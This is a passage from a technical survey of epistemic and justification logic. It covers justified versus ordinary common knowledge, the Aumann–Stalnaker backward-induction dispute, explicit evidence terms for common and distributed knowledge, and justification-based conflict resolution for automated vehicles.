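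Replacing C with J also restores the compactness that epistemic logic loses when we add C. The formulas E p, E²p, E³p, … cannot all be true together with ¬C p, but they are all true together with ¬J p at u in the two-world model.

Another advantage of J is that we can eliminate the cut rule, as the realization theorem requires. Logicians have also eliminated cuts from some systems for C, but Antonakos notes that the results for systems with finite proofs may be unsatisfactory. Yegor Bryukhov used the simpler behaviour of J to write an automated theorem prover for S4_n^J.

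It is less clear whether J also avoids the high computational complexity of C. Antonakos reported in 2013 that some experts expected it to, but limited conservativity gives a reason to doubt this. When ψ is a contradiction, the theorem implies that χ ∧ C φ can be true somewhere exactly when χ ∧ J φ can. So any proof that C is computationally hard also applies to J if it uses only formulas of this form.

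The main thing we lose by using J instead of C is induction. J φ implies every level of mutual knowledge, but all those levels together don't imply J φ. Nor can we infer φ → J φ from the theorem φ → E φ. The proof that the two generals need common knowledge to attack depends on this kind of inference. It doesn't show that they need justified common knowledge, because J's relation could link a moment when they are attacking to one when they are not. We can therefore use J to work out the consequences of common knowledge, but we need C to prove that a task requires it.

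### Do announcements produce something stronger than common knowledge?

Antonakos reports Artemov's claim that publicly announcing a basic fact produces universal knowledge rather than common knowledge. Under the usual definition, publicly announcing p does produce universal knowledge, because it deletes the worlds where p is false and leaves p true at every remaining world, whether or not the agents can reach it. But universal knowledge implies common knowledge, so the announcement produces both. It is therefore also correct to say that such announcements produce common knowledge, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does in its example of the late instructor.

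The stronger description can also depend on facts that don't affect what anyone knows. At u in the two-world model, Ann and Bob already have common knowledge of p. If somebody announces p, we delete v, and p becomes universal knowledge, although neither Ann nor Bob has learned anything.

We could also represent the announcement without deleting worlds, by removing every link between a world where p is true and one where it is false. At the worlds where p is true, any formula built from basic statements, K_i and C then has the same truth value as it would if we had deleted the other worlds. But the worlds where p is false are still in the model, so p is not universal knowledge. The two-world model has no such links, so the announcement doesn't change it. Artemov's claim therefore depends partly on how we choose to represent announcements.

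It is also unclear whether truth at every world is a form of knowledge. In *Knowing the Model*, Artemov (2016) gives the example of Ann watching Bob toss a coin. She knows that it will land heads or tails, but she is unaware of Q, the condition that the bets are so high that she should not play without insurance. Ann considers two worlds possible, and Q is true at both, so she would know Q in an ordinary possible-worlds model. To make her ignorant of Q, we would have to add worlds where it is false, but she has never thought of such worlds.

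Artemov's solution is to start with a complete description of each world, including what the agents know there, instead of calculating their knowledge from the links. For example, if we keep only two worlds, p can be true at both while Ann knows it at only one. Artemov proves that all the worlds compatible with a set of assumptions form an ordinary possible-worlds model exactly when the assumptions imply that they are themselves common knowledge. So the agents can infer p from its truth at every remaining world only if they know which worlds remain. A successful public announcement gives them this knowledge, but deleting worlds does not explain how.

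### The dispute between Aumann and Stalnaker

Artemov's most substantial use of the distinction concerns games. Ann moves first, then Bob, then Ann again, and at each move the player can stop the game or go on. Each of them gets 2 if Ann stops at her first move, 1 if Bob stops, 0 if Ann stops at her last move, and 3 if nobody stops. We can find the best moves by backward induction, starting at the end. At her last move, Ann should go on, because 3 is better than 0. Bob can foresee this, so he should go on too, and so should Ann at the start.

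Aumann proved that players with common knowledge of their rationality will follow backward induction, while Stalnaker proved that they may not. The survey *Rationality and knowledge in game theory* lists several apparently contradictory conclusions about such games, including that common knowledge of rationality is inconsistent in them.

Stalnaker's argument uses a model with five states:

| State | Ann's first move | Bob's move | Ann's last move | States Ann considers possible | States Bob considers possible |
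|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (actual) | stop | stop | go on | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | go on | stop | go on | 2 | 2, 3 |
| 3 | go on | stop | stop | 3 | 2, 3 |
| 4 | go on | go on | go on | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | go on | go on | stop | 5 | 5 |

A move in the table is what the player would do if the game got that far. In state 1, Ann stops immediately. This is rational, because Bob would stop if she went on, and she would get 1 instead of 2. To check whether Bob's plan is rational too, Stalnaker asks what Bob would think if Ann did go on, which takes us to state 2. Her move has surprised him, and he can no longer exclude state 3, where she stops at her last move. If Bob goes on, he may get 3 or 0, so it is not irrational to stop and take 1. Ann's plan for her last move is also rational, since she would go on and get 3. Both players are therefore rational in state 1. Neither considers any other state possible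 there, so their rationality is common knowledge, yet they do not follow backward induction.

In *To believe, or not to believe*, Artemov (2010) accepts this result but argues that the players do not have common *knowledge* of rationality. C at state 1 depends only on state 1, whereas Bob's rationality depends on state 2, which nobody can reach from state 1. Bob loses confidence in Ann as soon as she makes an unexpected move. Knowledge is not supposed to be open to revision in this way, so Artemov thinks the example is about common belief in rationality.

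Artemov proposes a stronger condition, "robust knowledge of rationality", under which the players keep common knowledge of their rationality throughout the game, even after a surprise. We can express this with J by including links from state 1 to the states that matter after unexpected moves. Rationality is then not justified common knowledge at state 1, because Ann is irrational in state 3, where she would stop at her last move and get 0 when she could have had 3. Stalnaker's example therefore no longer satisfies the premise of Aumann's theorem. If the players did satisfy the stronger premise, Bob would still expect Ann to go on at her last move, so he would go on too, and Ann would have no reason to stop at the start.

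Bob has reason to keep trusting Ann after she makes a move that looks irrational. Artemov points out that people make random errors and misunderstand each other, and that a single mistake rarely disqualifies them. For example, at the Battle of Barnet in 1471, soldiers in fog shot at their own allies, who concluded they had been betrayed and began to withdraw.

Losing trust after a surprise can also make it impossible to say which move is rational. In another of Artemov's games, Holmes moves first and Moriarty second. Suppose it is rational for Holmes to end the game. If he goes on instead, Moriarty will lose trust in his rationality and end the game, which is better for Holmes than ending it himself. Suppose instead that it is rational for Holmes to go on. Moriarty will then keep trusting him and go on too, which is worse for Holmes than ending the game. Both assumptions lead to a contradiction.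 These arguments make it reasonable for Bob to keep trusting Ann in some games, but they don't show that he must always do so.

Calling J a kind of common knowledge also faces a more general objection. What agents know at a world, including what they know about each other, depends only on the worlds reachable from it. Deleting the other worlds doesn't change the truth value at that world of any formula built from basic statements, K_i and C, but it may change the truth value of J φ. So two groups could know exactly the same things and still differ in their justified common knowledge.

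The formulas that are common knowledge in a group may not determine which worlds are reachable. Simon (1999), in *The difference between common knowledge of formulas and sets*, merges the agents' overlapping partition cells into larger cells. For several agents who satisfy S5, the set of all formulas that are common knowledge fits either exactly one merged cell or uncountably many.

This objection has a good reply in the game. State 2 is unreachable from state 1, but Ann's decision to stop depends on what Bob would do there. J's additional links describe what the players would know after a surprise, and that question has a definite answer even if the surprise never happens. The worlds we delete after an announcement need not have any such role.

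Even so, we don't need J to describe the disagreement about the game. Halpern (2016), in *Substantive rationality and backward induction*, traces it to the sentence "if Bob were to move, he would be rational", which Aumann and Stalnaker interpret differently. On Aumann's interpretation, Bob would still know what he knows at state 1. He knows there that Ann would go on at her last move, so his plan to stop is irrational because it would give him 1 instead of 3. The players therefore lack ordinary common knowledge of rationality, and the example does not contradict Aumann's theorem. Halpern proves both Aumann's and Stalnaker's results in a single model, under different assumptions. Ordinary common knowledge is too weak for backward induction only if we accept Stalnaker's interpretation, on which a surprise can change what Bob knows about Ann.

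## Can common knowledge carry its own explicit evidence?

Artemov's terms record evidence for J φ, which can be stronger than common knowledge, as in the lamp example, where Ann and Bob had common knowledge without shared evidence. Bucheli, Kuznets and Studer introduced a logic with terms for C φ itself in *Explicit Evidence Systems with Common Knowledge* (2010) and published a fuller account in *Justifications for Common Knowledge* (2011).

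C φ stands for the infinite list E φ, E²φ, E³φ and so on, so a proof of it would be an infinite list of proofs. But terms are finite, so we need a finite expression from which we can produce as many of those proofs as we like.

### Evidence for one agent, for everyone and in common

The logic has separate terms for each purpose. We write t:_A φ when t is Ann's evidence for φ, t:_E φ when t is everyone's evidence for φ, and t:_C φ when t is common evidence for φ. The agents' own terms obey the principles of the Logic of Proofs. Common evidence has application and sum, and five further principles connect the different kinds of term. For Ann and Bob, they are:

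| Principle | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Tupling | (s:_A φ ∧ t:_B φ) → ⟨s, t⟩:_E φ | If Ann and Bob each have evidence for φ, the pair is everyone's evidence for φ. |
| Projection | t:_E φ → [π_A t]:_A φ, and the same for Bob | Ann's part of everyone's evidence is evidence for her. |
| Head | t:_C φ → head(t):_E φ | Common evidence for φ gives everyone evidence for φ. |
| Tail | t:_C φ → tail(t):_E(t:_C φ) | It also gives everyone evidence that it is common evidence for φ. |
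| Induction | (φ ∧ t:_C(φ → s:_E φ)) → ind(t, s):_C φ | If φ is true, and t is common evidence that s is everyone's evidence for φ whenever φ is true, then ind(t, s) is common evidence for φ. |

Head and tail are the two halves of the fixed-point axiom, C φ → E(φ ∧ C φ), which is also known as co-closure. (Bucheli and colleagues write ccl₁ and ccl₂ for these operations.)

Suppose that r is common evidence for p and s is common evidence for p → q. We can build common evidence for q, and then take it apart again:

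1. [s·r]:_C q follows by application.
2. head(s·r):_E q follows from line 1, so everyone has evidence for q.
3. [π_A head(s·r)]:_A q follows by projection and gives Ann's own evidence for q.
4. tail(s·r):_E([s·r]:_C q) also follows from line 1, so everyone has evidence that s·r is common evidence for q.

To reach the second level, let the constant c be common evidence for the head principle. Everyone can combine head(c) with the evidence in line 4, which gives

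[head(c)·tail(s·r)]:_E(head(s·r):_E q).

This is E²q with its evidence written out. The dot now joins two of everyone's terms, so Ann applies her part of the first term to her part of the second, and Bob does the same with his. We can repeat this step for every further level, so the finite term s·r replaces the infinite list.

Application combines only terms of the same kind. If r were Ann's private evidence for p and s were Bob's private evidence for p → q, then s·r would not be a term.

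Induction can turn separate pieces of evidence into common evidence. Let φ be "it is five o'clock", and let a and b be what Ann and Bob see when they look at the same clock from different seats. Suppose t is common evidence that, whenever it is five, a shows this to Ann and b shows it to Bob. Then, at five o'clock, ind(t, ⟨a, b⟩) is common evidence for φ, even though Ann and Bob never share what they see. The lamp example works the same way. But t must already be common evidence. Constants provide common evidence for the axioms of the logic, while we have to assume it for facts about the room.

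We don't need to assume a checker principle for common evidence, because we can define a checker. If c is common evidence for the tail principle, then ind(c, tail(t)) is common evidence that t is common evidence for φ. But there can be no checker for everyone's evidence, because deleting the terms from its checker principle would give E φ → E²φ, which is not valid.

### What the terms do in a model

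A model for this logic is an ordinary possible-worlds model with an added evidence function, which lists the formulas that each term supports at each world. For t:_C φ to be true at a world, the function must list φ under t there, and φ must be true at every reachable world. So t:_C φ implies C φ, but φ can be common knowledge even when no term is common evidence for it.

Bucheli and colleagues prove that the logic is sound and complete for these models. The completeness proof is easier than the one for C. The usual single model built from maximal consistent sets works here because, if t:_C φ is not in a set, the evidence function does not list φ under t.

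They also prove a very strong finite model property: every formula that isn't a theorem is false in some model with only one world. In such a model, the evidence function plays the role that accessibility relations usually play. One such model has evidence for p at every finite level of mutual knowledge but no term that is common evidence for p. Compactness, which fails for C, therefore holds for this logic, but only because evidence at every finite level does not guarantee common evidence.

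For two agents, the logic is a conservative extension of an earlier one by Yavorskaya, in which each agent has their own Logic of Proofs and no evidence passes between them. This means that the new logic proves nothing new in the old language. To show this, Bucheli and colleagues delete every term that contains a part belonging to everyone or to common knowledge, so that t:φ becomes φ. The induction principle, for example, becomes (φ ∧ (φ → φ)) → φ, which is trivially true. The constants need care because a few axioms turn into theorems that are not axioms of Yavorskaya's logic. Apart from this, adding common evidence does not change what follows from the agents' private evidence.

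### Two ways for the generals to fail

In the coordinated attack problem, the term for common knowledge shows what an attack depends on. Let att mean that both generals attack, and let del mean that the first message, which gives the time of the attack, has arrived.

1. t:_C(att → s:_E att): there is common evidence that they attack only if both have evidence that they are attacking.
2. att → ind(t, s):_C att follows from line 1 by induction.
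3. r:_C(att → del): there is common evidence that nobody attacks unless the message has arrived.
4. att → [r·ind(t, s)]:_C del follows from lines 2 and 3 by application.

So the generals can attack only if there is common evidence for del. Bucheli and colleagues describe two situations in which there is none. In both, General B has received the message m₁ and General A has received the acknowledgement m₂, so the formulas m₁:_B del and m₂:_A(m₁:_B del) are true.

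In the first, familiar situation, B cannot rule out that the acknowledgement got lost, and a chain of three links leads to a world where even the first message never arrived.

The second situation has only one world, so neither general has any doubts. The evidence function lists only what m₁ and m₂ support and whatever the principles of the logic add. No term is common evidence for del, because if one were, we could delete the terms and conclude that (K_B del ∧ K_A K_B del) → C del is a theorem of the ordinary logic of common knowledge, which it is not. Bucheli and colleagues suggest a practical example of missing evidence, an acknowledgement that the recipient does not accept because it arrives without a signature.

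They conclude that common knowledge cannot emerge in the second situation either. But del is common knowledge there by the reachability definition, because it is true at the only world. The generals lack common evidence for it, but this prevents an attack only if we keep the assumption in line 1 that they never attack without evidence.

### When agents can check each other's evidence

Sending everybody a term for common knowledge doesn't usually create common knowledge, for the same reasons that sending a plain statement doesn't. But recipients can check the evidence they are sent, so they don't need to trust the sender.

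Yavorskaya studied agents who can always check each other's evidence. If t is Ann's evidence for φ, Bob has a term !_B t that verifies this. Bucheli and colleagues observe that adding this operation to their logic makes all individual knowledge common. One way to see this is:

1. t:_A φ → !t:_A(t:_A φ) is Ann's own checker principle.
2. t:_A φ → [!_B t]:_B(t:_A φ) is the new principle.
3. t:_A φ → ⟨!t, !_B t⟩:_E(t:_A φ) follows by tupling.
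4. t:_A φ → u:_C(t:_A φ) follows by induction, where u is built with ind from the pair in line 3 and common evidence for line 3 itself.
5. t:_A φ → [d·u]:_C φ follows by application, where d is common evidence that t:_A φ implies φ.

This gives the same result as the inheritance axiom, but t can now start out as Ann's own evidence. The assumption is demanding, because Ann's evidence for p would become common knowledge as soon as she had it, so Bob could never be ignorant of p. As Bucheli and colleagues point out, the operation assumes reliable and immediate communication, which excludes systems where messages take an unknown time to arrive.

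### The realization problem for C

If we delete the terms from any theorem of this logic, we get a theorem of the modal logic of common knowledge for S4 agents. The realization problem is whether we can always do the reverse, starting from a theorem of the modal logic and replacing every K_i, E and C with terms to get a theorem of the original logic. Artemov's positive answer for J does not settle this, because J has no induction axiom.

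One obstacle is the induction rule, which Bucheli, Kuznets and Studer argue in *Two Ways to Common Knowledge* (2009) is badly suited to a logic with evidence. Such a logic should have internalization, which means that whenever φ is a theorem, t:φ is also a theorem for some term t. Constants and application usually guarantee this, but a further rule would need its own operation, and it is not obvious what that operation would be. An axiom needs only a constant, so they use the induction axiom instead.

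They prove that the two approaches yield the same theorems. For factive knowledge, we can derive the rule from the axiom as follows:

1. Suppose φ → E(φ ∧ ψ) is a theorem.
2. (φ ∧ ψ) → E(φ ∧ ψ) follows from line 1.
3. C((φ ∧ ψ) → E(φ ∧ ψ)) follows by necessitation.
4. (φ ∧ ψ) → C(φ ∧ ψ) follows by the induction axiom.
5. φ → (φ ∧ ψ) follows from line 1, since whatever everyone knows is true.
6. φ → C ψ follows from lines 4 and 5.

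Each of these steps has a counterpart with evidence terms. Suppose s is everyone's evidence for φ ∧ ψ in line 1, t is common evidence for line 2, and c is common evidence for (φ ∧ ψ) → ψ. Then the evidence for ψ in line 6 is c·ind(t, s).

A harder obstacle is that realization algorithms usually start from a derivation without the cut rule. In the best-known cut-free systems for C, we prove C φ from infinitely many premises, one E^k φ for each k. We need one finite term that covers all the premises, but terms found for each premise separately might have nothing in common. Jäger, Kretz and Studer devised a cut-free system with finite proofs, but Bucheli and colleagues found its structure hard to use for realization.

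Fitting developed a method that needs no cut-free proofs. It collects all the candidate realizations of a modal formula. If no disjunction of them is a theorem, the modal formula is false at some world in the model built from maximal consistent sets. Usually this shows that the formula is not a theorem. Bucheli (2012), in *Justification Logics with Common Knowledge*, works through the method for C and identifies the step that fails. C's relation has extra links in this model, so the model is not a proper model of common knowledge, and a formula that is false in it may still be a theorem.

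The rest of the proof would work. The usual repair is to merge worlds until the model is finite and its relation for C is correct. But this requires knowing that the original model satisfies the induction axiom, and it is unclear whether it does, because its worlds are sets of formulas with terms rather than modal formulas.

### Proofs that go round in a loop

*Two Ways to Common Knowledge* also offers a third kind of cut-free system, in which proofs can have infinitely long branches. Suppose we want to prove C p from E p and C(p → E p). By the fixed-point equation, we must show that everyone knows p and that everyone knows C p. The first is given. For the second, consider any world one link away. Both p and p → E p are true there, so E p is too, and C(p → E p) remains true. We now have to prove C p at this world from the same assumptions we started with.

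This circular argument is acceptable because each pass takes us one link further and establishes p there, so p is true at the end of every chain. Circular arguments normally prove nothing, so to separate good loops from bad ones, the system requires every infinite branch to unfold, infinitely often, a C that it is trying to prove.

*A realization theorem for the modal logic of transitive closure K+* (Shamkanov, 2024) uses proofs of this kind to solve a closely related problem. K⁺ has one operator that covers the worlds a single link away and another that covers all worlds reachable by one or more links. If we interpret the first as "everyone knows", the second is common knowledge. Shamkanov's evidence terms have the operations head, tail and ind, and the theorem shows that we can always replace both operators with such terms. The proofs may be infinite, but each has only finitely many different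 parts, so we can draw it as a finite diagram with loops. Shamkanov also proves a counterpart of the induction rule for terms. If a term w justifies both φ and ψ whenever φ is true, we can build a term from w that justifies ψ at every reachable world.

This result shows that being a greatest fixed point does not by itself make C unrealizable. But K⁺ has no separate operators for Ann and Bob, and it does not assume that knowledge is factive or obeys axiom 4. Shamkanov described the problem as still open for the logic of common knowledge itself, and no solution appears to have been published since.

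### Making the agents' evidence explicit with J

The corresponding problem for J does have a complete solution. Artemov's realization theorem replaces J with terms but leaves the operators K_i as they are. Antonakos (2013), in *Explicit Generic Common Knowledge*, replaces them all. The resulting logic is called LP_n(LP), for n agents who each have the Logic of Proofs and a body of shared evidence that also obeys it. If [t]φ means that t is shared evidence for φ, the connection principle becomes

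[t]φ → t:_i φ, for every agent i.

The same term appears on both sides because the shared evidence is also the agent's evidence. In the logic of Bucheli and colleagues, Ann instead has to extract her part, π_A head(t), from the common evidence t.

The theorem J φ → J K_A φ shows what the new logic adds. In Artemov's version, the conclusion is that there is shared evidence for K_A φ. In LP_n(LP) it is

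[x]φ → [c·!x](x:_A φ),

where c justifies the connection principle for Ann. We now learn which evidence Ann has for φ, namely x. Antonakos proves that every theorem of S4_n^J has a version like this, with a term in place of each J and each K_i. The proof starts from a cut-free derivation, as Artemov's does.

In the models for LP_n(LP), each term has a set of formulas that it justifies for each agent at each world, and another set that it justifies as shared evidence. Every agent's set must include the shared set, but the agents' sets can otherwise differ. For example, the same photograph could justify φ for Ann but not for Bob, who doesn't recognize the place.

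However, LP_n(LP) has no operation like ind. It cannot combine what Ann sees of the clock with what Bob sees to produce shared evidence that it is five o'clock, and it cannot derive line 2 of the argument about the generals. We currently have to choose between this logic, for which realization is proved, and one that includes induction, for which it is not.

### Explicit common belief

*Logical Theories of Collective Attitudes and the Belief Base Perspective* (Lorini and Rapion, 2022) makes common belief explicit without using terms. Each agent has a belief base, which is the set of formulas the agent explicitly believes. The agent implicitly believes whatever is true at every world the model allows in which all those formulas are true.

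Implicit common belief is the usual fixed point, applied to implicit beliefs. Lorini and Rapion define explicit common belief, written ▽φ, by a publicity condition:

▽φ is true if and only if everyone's belief base contains both φ and ▽φ.

The definition only requires us to check whether the formula ▽φ is on a list, so it is not viciously circular. If φ and ▽φ are both on everyone's list, everyone implicitly believes both, so by the induction rule explicit common belief implies implicit common belief.

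Implicit common belief does not imply explicit common belief. Suppose that at every world in a model, everyone's belief base contains just p and p → q. Then q is an implicit common belief, but nobody believes it explicitly. So q need not be an explicit common belief even when p and p → q both are. Common evidence behaves differently. If s is common evidence for p → q and r is common evidence for p, application always provides the term s·r as common evidence for q. Unlike a belief base, which stores only premises, this term also records the inference drawn from them.

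Leaving out the reasoning makes the logic simpler:

| | Implicit common belief | Explicit common belief |
|---|---|---|
| Compactness | fails | holds |
| Completeness | weak only | strong |
| Cost of deciding whether a formula can be true, for two or more agents | EXPTIME-complete | PSPACE-complete |

The lower complexity applies to a language with implicit belief for individuals but no operator for implicit common belief. Lorini and Rapion expect that a language with both explicit and implicit common belief would remain in EXPTIME.

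The complexity also stays in PSPACE if we add an operator for learning, which puts a formula into the bases of some agents. A group learns φ publicly when each member privately adds two formulas, φ and ▽φ, to their base. If the neighbours behind their drapes all added ▽φ after seeing the vandalism, each perhaps assuming that the others were watching openly, they would have an explicit common belief that the vandalism had happened. They would all be right that this belief was common, although the event was never public. Ordinary common belief is self-fulfilling in the same way, because C φ is equivalent to E(φ ∧ C φ).

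Lorini and Rapion apply their logic to two robots at opposite ends of a narrow passage. The robots pass safely if both keep right or both keep left, and otherwise collide. An obedient robot performs an obligatory action if it explicitly believes that the action is obligatory and that the other robot is obedient. Suppose the robots have explicit common belief about what obedience means and that both are obedient. If they then publicly learn that keeping right is obligatory, they have implicit common belief that both will keep right, even if neither has this conclusion in its belief base.

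## What justifies a conclusion that no single agent can reach?

In the Logic of Proofs, where terms have no owners, Ann's evidence t for p and Bob's evidence s for p → q combine into a justification s·t for q, which neither of them can justify alone. The logic of common evidence has no such term. Application, the operation that forms s·t, combines reasons the way distributed knowledge combines information. We can state this parallel exactly in a logic that records who owns each piece of evidence and still lets agents pool their evidence.

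### Evidence that belongs to a group

Ghari, in *Distributed Knowledge with Justifications* (2012), treats the group as one more holder of evidence. We write t:_A φ when Ann accepts t as a justification for φ, and t:_D φ when t is evidence that the members would have for φ if they pooled their justifications. Nobody needs to have assembled this evidence yet. Each member has their own variables and constants, and every member's term is also a term for the group, which has its own application and sum. The usual principles hold for each holder, and one axiom connects them:

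t:_i φ → t:_D φ, for every member i and every term t of that member.

This is K_i φ → D φ with the evidence written out. The group's justification for q follows in four lines:

1. t:_A p → t:_D p is the new axiom for Ann.
2. s:_B(p → q) → s:_D(p → q) is the new axiom for Bob.
3. s:_D(p → q) → (t:_D p → [s·t]:_D q) is application for the group.
4. (t:_A p ∧ s:_B(p → q)) → [s·t]:_D q follows from lines 1 to 3.

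The term s·t shows which of Ann's and Bob's many pieces of evidence the group needs. It also shows that the group would need nothing from Grace if she joined.

Ghari proves that in every theorem about distributed knowledge, we can replace each K_i with a term for agent i and each D with a term for the group so that the result is still a theorem. This holds whether the agents satisfy K, T, S4 or S5. The same realization problem is still open for common knowledge, which is harder because, unlike D, it has an induction axiom.

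One step of the 2012 proof does not work as written. The proof uses a model in which the group's evidence has its own accessibility relation. This relation is contained in the intersection of the members' relations but can be smaller, because the group also has its own variables, which may stand for evidence that the members' terms do not supply. Ghari evaluates D over the whole intersection but at one point checks a formula only at the worlds accessible under the smaller relation. We can fix this by evaluating D over the smaller relation throughout. The axioms for D remain true, since K_i φ → D φ requires only that D's relation be contained in each agent's.

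Ghari's later article, *Distributed Knowledge Justification Logics*, contains the full theory. It shows that adding group evidence to the logics makes nothing new provable about the members' own evidence, and that the logics are complete for several kinds of model, including single-world models. It also identifies a class of models that satisfy the principle of full communication, under which anything the group has distributed knowledge of follows from formulas its members know.

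### When pooling and application are the same operation

Ghari distinguishes between agents and their evidence, but *Dynamic Conflict Resolution Using Justification Based Reasoning* (Damm, Fränzle and colleagues, 2019) drops this distinction. The paper's goal is for automated vehicles to explain their decisions in traffic, and for this purpose it treats a radar sensor both as something that has information and as a reason for accepting that information. If E is a non-empty set of sources, E:φ means that φ follows from the pooled information of the sources in E. Axiom K and the necessitation rule hold for every such set, but factivity does not, because sensors can be wrong.

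Two principles could describe how sets of sources combine:

| Principle | Formula |
|---|---|
| Monotonicity | E:φ → F:φ, if E is part of F |
| Application | E:(φ → ψ) → (F:φ → (E ∪ F):ψ) |

Damm and colleagues state that these are equivalent. To derive application from monotonicity:

1. E:(φ → ψ) → (E ∪ F):(φ → ψ) is monotonicity.
2. F:φ → (E ∪ F):φ is monotonicity too.
3. (E ∪ F):(φ → ψ) → ((E ∪ F):φ → (E ∪ F):ψ) is axiom K.
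4. Application follows from lines 1 to 3.

For the other direction, suppose that E is part of F, so that F ∪ E is just F:

1. F:(φ → φ) follows by necessitation, because φ → φ is a theorem.
2. F:(φ → φ) → (E:φ → F:φ) is application.
3. E:φ → F:φ follows from lines 1 and 2.

Axiom K is the special case of application in which E and F are the same set. So, given necessitation, application is equivalent to K and monotonicity together. Building a justification out of several pieces of evidence is then the same operation as pooling the information of several agents.

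### What the terms no longer record

The equivalence depends on necessitation for every term, which the Logic of Proofs does not have. There, only certain terms justify a given logical truth, and any term built with them records their use. If every term justifies every logical truth, the order of the terms stops mattering:

1. t:φ → t:((φ → ψ) → ψ) follows by necessitation and K, because φ implies (φ → ψ) → ψ.
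2. t:((φ → ψ) → ψ) → (s:(φ → ψ) → [t·s]:ψ) is application.

So if s justifies φ → ψ and t justifies φ, then t·s justifies ψ just as s·t does. Repetition also stops mattering. If s justifies both φ → ψ and φ, application gives s·s as a justification for ψ, but s alone already justifies ψ by axiom K. Hagemann (2021) points out in *Towards a Formalisation of Justification and Justifiability* that s·t, t·s and s·(t·t) all become the set {s, t}.

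Some of the distinctions that motivated justification terms survive this. In the Red Barn example, the impression of a barn and the impression of a red barn are still different sources, so one can give knowledge while the other does not. But we can no longer distinguish a proof of 0 = 0 from a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, because every source justifies the theorem in any model where it is true at every world.

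Damm and colleagues leave out the sum operation because they could not find a meaningful example of its use. Yet monotonicity is the sum principle written for sets, so {s, t} now stands for both s·t and s + t, which can hide a real difference. In the committee example, the members agree that a project deserves funding exactly when its idea is innovative and its team is strong. Let u be one member's evidence that the idea is not innovative and v another's evidence that the team is weak. Either is enough to reject the project, so the justification for rejecting it is a sum, [a·u + b·v], where a and b come from the funding criterion. The two members on the other side have evidence x that the idea is innovative and y that the team is strong. They need both to justify funding, so their justification combines x and y by application. The sets {u, v} and {x, y} look alike, and we have to check their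 subsets to find the difference. Given the criterion, {u} justifies a conclusion about funding and {x} does not.

The graded beliefs defined by Lorini and Rozplokhas reflect this difference. With the strengths used before, the two opponents hold their beliefs about the project with strengths 1 and 4, and together believe with strength 4 that it does not deserve funding. To remove this conclusion, we would have to discard both of their beliefs, which have a total strength of 5. The two supporters hold their beliefs with strengths 3 and 2, but together believe with a strength of only 1 that the project deserves funding, because discarding the weaker belief is enough to remove their conclusion.

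These losses are acceptable because necessitation exposes contradictions. Suppose s justifies φ ∧ ψ and t justifies ¬φ. To derive a contradiction, we need the logical truth that φ ∧ ψ implies φ. In ordinary justification logic, a constant would have to supply it and would appear in the final term, but that constant doesn't help an engineer find out which sensor is at fault.

### When the radar and the lidar disagree

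In the earlier example, a car's radar and lidar disagree about whether the car behind is fast. If ⊥ stands for a contradiction, we get:

1. {radar, lidar}:fast follows from radar:fast by monotonicity.
2. {radar, lidar}:¬fast follows from lidar:¬fast in the same way.
3. {radar, lidar}:⊥ follows from lines 1 and 2 by axiom K.

The two sensors together therefore justify every statement, as Carol's and Dan's conflicting beliefs about the lamp did. Damm and colleagues deal with this by distinguishing three notions:

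| Notion | Definition | Can its information be contradictory? |
|---|---|---|
| Belief atom | A single source, such as a sensor, a traffic rule or a goal, which we accept or reject as a whole | no |
| Belief entity | An atom, or a combination of entities that we have singled out | no |
| Belief group | Any non-empty set of entities | yes |

A justification graph shows which entities we have singled out. Arrows lead from each entity to its components, never form a loop, and end at the atoms. An entity has all the information that its components have together, and may have more. The radar and the lidar form a belief group, but they cannot both be components of one entity, because that entity would inherit line 3. The car therefore has two entities. One combines the radar with everything else the car has observed, such as that the road ahead is free for 500 metres, and the other combines the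 lidar with those same observations. Only entities count when the car decides what is possible, so it considers both worlds where the other car is fast and worlds where it is slow, but never has to reason from a contradiction.

The car then looks for a plan that works in all these worlds. If it only has to drive slowly and avoid a collision, it can stay in its lane until the other car has passed. Suppose instead that there is an obstacle in its lane and its goal is to move over behind the other car if that car is fast, and in front of it if it is slow. No single plan achieves this in every world. If the other car sends a message that it is fast, and our car ranks this message above its own sensors, it can discard the worlds based on the lidar. Damm and colleagues have the cars exchange observations first. Only if that is not enough do the cars exchange plans, then goals, and finally negotiate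 about which goals to give up, so that they reveal no more than they have to.

If sources contain only statements about the world, and none about other sources, it is easy to check whether they can belong to one entity. Damm and colleagues prove that an entity can combine them exactly when all their statements can be true together, which ordinary software for propositional logic can test. We can use the same software to explain a conclusion φ by adding the assumption that the entity does not have φ, finding a minimal set of statements that is now contradictory, and reading off their sources.

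### What to believe when sources conflict

Hagemann, one of the designers of justification graphs, later replaced the fixed graph with a general definition, under which a statement is justifiable if some consistent group of sources has it. The car believes φ if φ is justifiable and ¬φ is not. *Variations on distributed belief* (2024) defines two related notions for groups of agents, using the maximal subgroups whose beliefs are consistent. A distributed belief is bold if at least one of these subgroups has it, which amounts to being justifiable, and cautious if all of them have it.

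To compare the three, suppose the radar indicates that the other car is fast and close, while the lidar indicates that it is slow and wide. The largest consistent groups are then {radar} and {lidar}.

| Statement | Cautious | Hagemann's belief | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car is close or wide. | yes | yes | yes |
| The car is close. | no | yes | yes |
| The car is fast. | no | no | yes |
| The car is close and wide. | no | no | no |

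Under bold belief, the car can believe both "fast" and "slow". Hagemann's notion never allows belief in both a statement and its negation, but the car can believe "close" and believe "wide" without believing "close and wide", because the only pair of sensors with both pieces of information is contradictory. Cautious belief avoids both problems but leaves the car with few beliefs.

Treating goals as sources causes a further problem, which shows up in Hagemann's own example. A car has eight sources of information:

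| Source | Information |
|---|---|
| o₁ | The lane is blocked. |
| o₂ | There is a gap in the next lane, but not a large one. |
| r₁ | If the lane is blocked, brake or change lane. |
| r₂ | Change lane only if there is a gap. |
| r₃ | To drive fast, do not brake. |
| r₄ | To drive considerately, change lane only if there is a large gap. |
| g₁ | The goal for this trip is to drive fast. |
| g₂ | The default goal is to drive considerately. |

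Hagemann derives a contradiction and keeps track of the sources:

1. {r₃, g₁}: the car does not brake.
2. {o₁, r₁}: the car brakes or changes lane.
3. {o₁, r₁, r₃, g₁}: the car changes lane.
4. {r₄, g₂}: if the car changes lane, there is a large gap.
5. {o₁, r₁, r₃, r₄, g₁, g₂}: there is a large gap.
6. {o₁, o₂, r₁, r₃, r₄, g₁, g₂}: ⊥.

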